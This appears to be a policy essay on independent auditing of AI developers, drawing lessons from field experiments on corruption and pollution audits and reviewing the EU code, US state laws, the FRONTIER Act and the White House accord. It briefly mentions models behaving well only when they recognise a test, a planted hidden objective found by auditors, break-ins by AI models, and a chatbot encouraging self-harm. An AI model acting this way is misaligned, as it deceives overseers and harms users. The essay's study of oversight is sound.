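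| A chatbot encourages a user's self-harm | Often only relatives do, afterwards | Yes, relatives can sue | Partly, from test conversations and company records |
| A developer protects its model weights badly | No | Hardly anyone outside the company | Partly, by attempting a break-in |
| A model behaves well only when it recognises a test | No | Hardly anyone outside the company | Only indirectly |

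Like the Javanese labourer whose wages went missing, the rejected applicant has a strong reason to complain. But a single applicant can rarely tell whether a rejection was biased. The bias may show only when someone compares hundreds of cases, as Gender Shades did with photographs. An auditor can use complaints to decide where to look, then find out whether the complainants were unlucky or the software treats a whole group badly.

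Badly protected model weights are more like the missing gravel, because everyone would benefit from better security but nobody outside the company has much reason to work for it. Weak security is also harder to see than missing gravel. Inviting people to a public meeting would achieve little, and the trouble with monitoring groundwater in Brazil suggests that paying ordinary people to watch would not help much either. Auditors with access to the company should check security instead.

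Paid community monitors might work for visible harms that are each small but affect many people. For example, patients could record each mistake that a clinic's note-taking software makes with their dialect, even though no single mistake is worth a formal complaint. They would need access to the notes, and someone other than the software's developer should pay them.

### Roads have a true cost

Olken could check a village's accounts by digging up part of the road. Some claims about AI allow a similar check. An auditor can send forbidden requests through every route into a developer's models and count how many get past the filters. A bank's decisions can show how often its software approves men and women with similar finances.

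Nobody can directly measure the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe. If auditors disagree about that chance, nobody can check later whose estimate was closer. That makes it hard to tell whether an audit reduced the danger or to catch an auditor who understated it.

Counting disasters would not work either, because they are too rare. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and audits cut this to 0.7%, the same proportional reduction as in the Indonesian road experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 15,000 developer-years with audits and another 15,000 without. With ten developers in each group, that would take 1,500 years. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9% fall in workplace injuries because such injuries are common.

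The test roads suggest a partial substitute. Researchers can deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether auditors find it. In one such exercise, a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective. Researchers could run the same test with affected communities, using a fault that appears in a dialect or a job that auditors don't know well, and compare what each group finds. The test would measure skill at finding planted faults, and real ones may be harder to find. It also wouldn't show whether a developer would act on the findings.

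### Penalties

Audits in Java were most effective when officials faced an election. Patients in Uganda had no power over the clinic staff, and the report cards did not lead them to apply more pressure. In this respect, most outside reviews of AI developers resemble the Ugandan report cards more than the Californian inspections. METR can publish a damaging conclusion, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release. Publicity can still penalize a developer, since customers and investors may react, but few of them will read a technical review. Bereaved parents had more leverage because a court could order a company to pay damages.

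The Indonesian result also depended on officials knowing that the auditors would come. Similarly, Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in by its models while collecting files for METR to read. A developer that can decline a review, as Anthropic did with the UK's institute, is under much less pressure to look for such problems. Olken thinks that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost, but the experiment did not test this. Random checks would suit AI only if developers could not refuse when selected.

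Auditors of AI developers are likely to find many of the same problems as the Indonesian auditors, such as incomplete logs, undocumented approvals and tests that staff ran differently from the plan. These findings can be important, but they seldom prove that a model is dangerous, so a penalty only for proven danger would rarely apply. Penalizing every missing document would encourage developers to perfect their paperwork, whether or not their models became safer.

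Developers might also move risks to places auditors do not check, as Javanese officials may have done by hiring relatives. For example, a developer whose public products face strict audits could keep a riskier model for internal use.

### Capture

A neighbourhood head in Java could weaken community monitoring just by choosing who got a form. An AI company that consults the public usually has more control, because it can choose whom to ask, write the questions, remove answers it considers irrelevant and decide which results to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI published data from their consultations, but those data can't show what people who were never invited would have said.

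Having someone outside the company recruit the participants would be the equivalent of sending the forms home with schoolchildren. When a harm falls on a few people, such as wrongly rejected applicants, the outsider would need a list of them, and often only the company or its customers have one.

Companies can capture auditors too, as the plants in Gujarat did by choosing and paying them. Olken's experiment covered a single round of projects, and he warns that officials who met the same auditors year after year might learn to bribe them. Rotating auditors frequently might help, but the shortage of qualified evaluators would make that difficult for AI.

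## Requiring audits by law

In the field experiments, researchers made sure the audits took place. A legislature has to get companies to commission audits, get auditors to do them properly and make someone act on the results. New York City's law on hiring software is one of the few AI audit laws that has been in force long enough to judge.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer or the software's seller chooses and pays the auditor. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

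The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software passes 55% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although it may be sued under other laws.

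For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants. The investigators found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The other 373 may not have been breaking the law, because New York City's rules cover a tool only if it counts for more than any other factor in the decision or can overrule a human's conclusion. Each employer judges for itself whether its software meets that test, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is ignoring the law or has no software that the law covers.

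The New York State comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department mostly waited for complaints, and it had received two in about two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline were misdirected. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

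Complaints were a poor way to find violations, because an applicant who gets no notice usually doesn't know that software was involved. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts separately, so a year of violations could cost more than $500,000. But if an employer had only a 1% chance of getting caught, its expected fine for the year would be about $5,500 at most. An employer that cared only about money would then skip a $20,000 audit.

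Frontier developers are easier to police in one respect, because there are so few of them. An official can check in an afternoon which of a dozen companies have published no audit. A harder problem is that most of the schemes for frontier models also lack a pass mark.

### The EU's code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

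Under the code, a developer must evaluate a model itself and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. It can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The second is when the developer has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

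Both exceptions are sensible, since repeating every test for a minor update would waste evaluators' time and a developer can't hire evaluators when none are available. But the developer itself compares the new model with its older one, and the shortage of evaluators could make the exception for unavailability common. The developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including any outside evaluations or an explanation of why there were none, so officials can at least question a doubtful explanation. The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

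The code also helps evaluators whom the developer did not hire. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the EU AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. An outside evaluator's bad finding gives the Commission evidence for either measure but does not trigger one automatically.

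### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose information but not to undergo audits. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The law firm Alston & Bird says these reports must cover third-party evaluations, but a developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by saying so. The law does let California's attorney general seek up to $1 million each time a developer breaches its published framework. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore end up in court, though only after the model was on sale.

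New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law and does not require audits either. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes it as requiring an annual audit by an independent third party, with rules on what auditors can see, what records developers keep and what they publish. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, independent audits are the main feature that distinguishes the Illinois law from those of California and New York.

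Other states are preparing to license *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that would check AI developers against safety outcomes set by government. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators may consider in early 2027. Connecticut has gone further, enacting a law in spring 2026 that sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A certificate from an IVO would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.

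Accounts of California's SB 813 conflict. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported in June that the sponsors of SB 813 and another bill, AB 1405, were amending them to work together. In October the Transparency Coalition, which had testified for the bills, listed both among the year's new laws. SB 813 would bring people together to write standards for verifiers, and AB 1405 would bar unregistered auditors from selling AI audits. But AI Frontiers reports that SB 813 failed, and says it would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. The Transparency Coalition and AI Frontiers may be describing different versions of the bill.

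### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is a federal bill, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action after its referral to two committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. By 17 September, the full House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

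The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two checks. The simpler one is a yearly *compliance audit*, in which an outsider determines whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. It would apply to frontier model developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result.

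A developer could pass that audit with a weak framework, as long as it followed it. So the bill adds *verification* for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain an IVO with a federal licence to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, including for models they use only internally. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would issue the licences. The verifier could see unredacted records and interview staff, and each round would work as follows:

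1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the department the main findings, along with the verifier's opinion.

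The developer and officials would receive the final report at the same time, so the developer could not have it softened before officials saw it, though a verifier might still show the developer an earlier draft. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details from the public copy but would have to explain the redactions. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the under secretary to review redactions they considered too broad. Under METR's agreements with Anthropic, by contrast, METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions but has no official to appeal to.

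Under the bill, a developer that refused access or failed to respond to a report could be fined up to $1 million a day, but it would not be fined directly for rejecting a recommendation. The Commerce Department would write rules on when a developer must take corrective action, so the system's strength would depend heavily on those rules.

Under the bill's strongest provision, a verifier who finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost the developer $10 million a day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have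 to justify the order. This process would link an outside finding directly to a release decision, which METR's reviews have lacked. But the secretary could not use an emergency order if the verifier judged a risk unacceptable but not imminent.

### What counts as safe enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model should bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion:

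expected loss = 0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

The model passes, but if the chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $150 billion and the model would fail. No evaluator can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts. The test also adds up benefits and losses without considering who gets them, and much of the benefit might go to the developer and its customers while other people bear the risk.

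The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The under secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but could not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the company could fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An auditor who arrives months after a launch can read a test log but has trouble reconstructing a conversation in which managers dismissed a warning.

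The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for audits, transparency and incident reports on catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Developers would have one set of rules instead of several, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal ones. But if the Commerce Department wrote weak rules, Illinois could not require a stricter audit to make up for them.

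People affected by AI would have a small role. They could comment on draft rules, as they can on most federal regulations, and confidentially report serious incidents. Officials would have to review developers' reports, but could choose whether to review the public's. The bill also concerns only catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by an AI system or the parents of one child harmed by one.

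| Scheme and status | Who picks and pays the outsider | What the outsider can see | What the public can see | What follows a bad finding | Part for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: voluntary, under a binding law | The developer appoints the evaluator | Whatever access and information the evaluation needs | Summaries, where necessary | The Commission may investigate, fine or restrict | No set role |
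| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No outsider required | No set access | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules | Californians can report serious incidents |
| Illinois SB 315: enacted 2026 | The developer arranges a yearly audit | Access set by the law | Audit results, under the law's publication rules | At least publicity | No known role |
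| FRONTIER Act: a bill | The developer, which must use a licensed verifier if it is very large | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Redacted reports and summaries | A reply within 14 days; suspension if the risk is imminent | Comments on rules and incident reports |
| White House accord: voluntary | The company hires an auditor | Not defined | Not defined | An internal team and a board committee respond | No set role |
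| New York City Local Law 144: in force | The employer or the software's seller | Data on who was selected | Selection rates and impact ratios | Publicity, and possibly a lawsuit under other laws | Applicants get notice and can complain |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". Each company committed to put controls on its models, have an internal team monitor safety, bring in independent auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee oversee the results.

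The accord set no dates at first, but in early December the White House published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors' work, so a company could meet every date and still wait years for an audit report.

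Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to audit them, or leave the biggest risks out of the audit's scope. Customers might then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties and independent checks on the quality of their work.

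Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and so would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the criticism is correct. Anthropic already has Accenture and METR in its offices, and OpenAI has a pilot with four outside organisations. Because the accord does not define an auditor, both companies might meet the deadline without hiring anyone new.

The American government's testing is voluntary too. Its centre for AI testing has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. These agreements let officials evaluate models before release but don't give officials the power to block a release.

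### Should developers hire their own verifiers?

Supporters of IVOs argue, according to AI Frontiers' summary, that officials understand frontier models less well than the labs do and that rules written in advance go out of date. They therefore want the state to decide what counts as safe and to license private verifiers to work out how to test for it. They expect competition to give the verifiers a reason to improve their methods. The academic Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom turned a similar proposal into model legislation.

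Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, and Hadfield argue for the FRONTIER Act in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They point out that the public learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane can fly, and drug companies do not approve their own trials. They also expect steady demand for verification to draw engineers and security researchers out of the labs, which would ease the shortage of evaluators.

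AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Competition could then favour lenient verifiers, as it did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

One reply is that a verifier's reputation is worth more than any client. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. But the example also supports the objection, because Arthur Andersen approved the accounts despite having an enormous reputation to lose, and its collapse did not give Enron's investors their money back. Congress responded in 2002 by having a committee of independent directors choose the auditor and by creating a body to inspect auditors.

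The FRONTIER Act relies on licences to keep verifiers strict. Its rules would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, or if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to record unwelcome findings. The threat of losing a licence is a weaker deterrent where the risk is a rare catastrophe, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for many years before anything exposed it.

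Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill would protect licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe even if they had been careless. The only exception would be for death or serious injury that the victim or their representative could show, by clear and convincing evidence, was caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might risk certifying a frontier model, since one claim could bankrupt them.

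Legislators could keep licensed verifiers but stop developers from choosing their own. The under secretary could assign a verifier to each developer and pay the verifier from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. Under the bill, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, would instead report every year on whether verifiers are independent and whether there are enough of them.

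### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also has money at stake. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover and a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing damage at least that large. The insurer's expected loss is:

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year

An insurer that wrongly thought the chance was 0.2% might charge $20 million and would lose an average of $80 million a year. Insurers therefore have a reason to inspect the developer carefully, and to charge less if it improves its safeguards. A developer can still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would pay for its own mistake, whereas the losses from a lenient verifier's mistake fall mostly on other people.

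The incentive is weaker for catastrophes. With a 1% chance of a claim each year, the underpriced policy has a 90% chance of no claims in ten years, and by then the managers who sold it may have collected their bonuses and left. The insurer also has no reason to care about damage beyond the limit of its cover. In a $5 trillion catastrophe, it would pay 0.2% of the cost. It would pay even that only if a court would hold the developer liable, which could be hard to establish if, for example, a criminal used the model to make a weapon.

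Freedman and Hadfield reply that insurers currently have no trusted outside source on catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification would allow an insurance market to develop. If they are right, a law that required insurance before independent verification was available might leave developers unable to buy coverage, or insurers guessing at the price. But the two proposals could work together. An insurer could choose and pay the verifier, and it would want an accurate report because it would bear part of any loss.

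### The industry's own standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed creating one. The standards body would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI is also backing the FRONTIER Act, so at least one developer does not treat a standards body as a substitute for a law.

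FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund. It writes rules, inspects brokers and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could hire people who understand the models, and it could update its tests faster than a legislature could. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to design evaluations that measure what assessors want to know, so better tests would be valuable. But developers that pay for the body and help to write its tests could agree on standards they already meet. Freedman and Hadfield favour verifiers outside the labs over an industry-run body.

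Better tests also don't oblige anyone to act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement to fix the faults they find. FINRA can impose such requirements because federal law makes nearly all brokers who deal with the public join it, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without that legal backing could bind only the companies that chose to join. Meta might not join, since Gold reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea.
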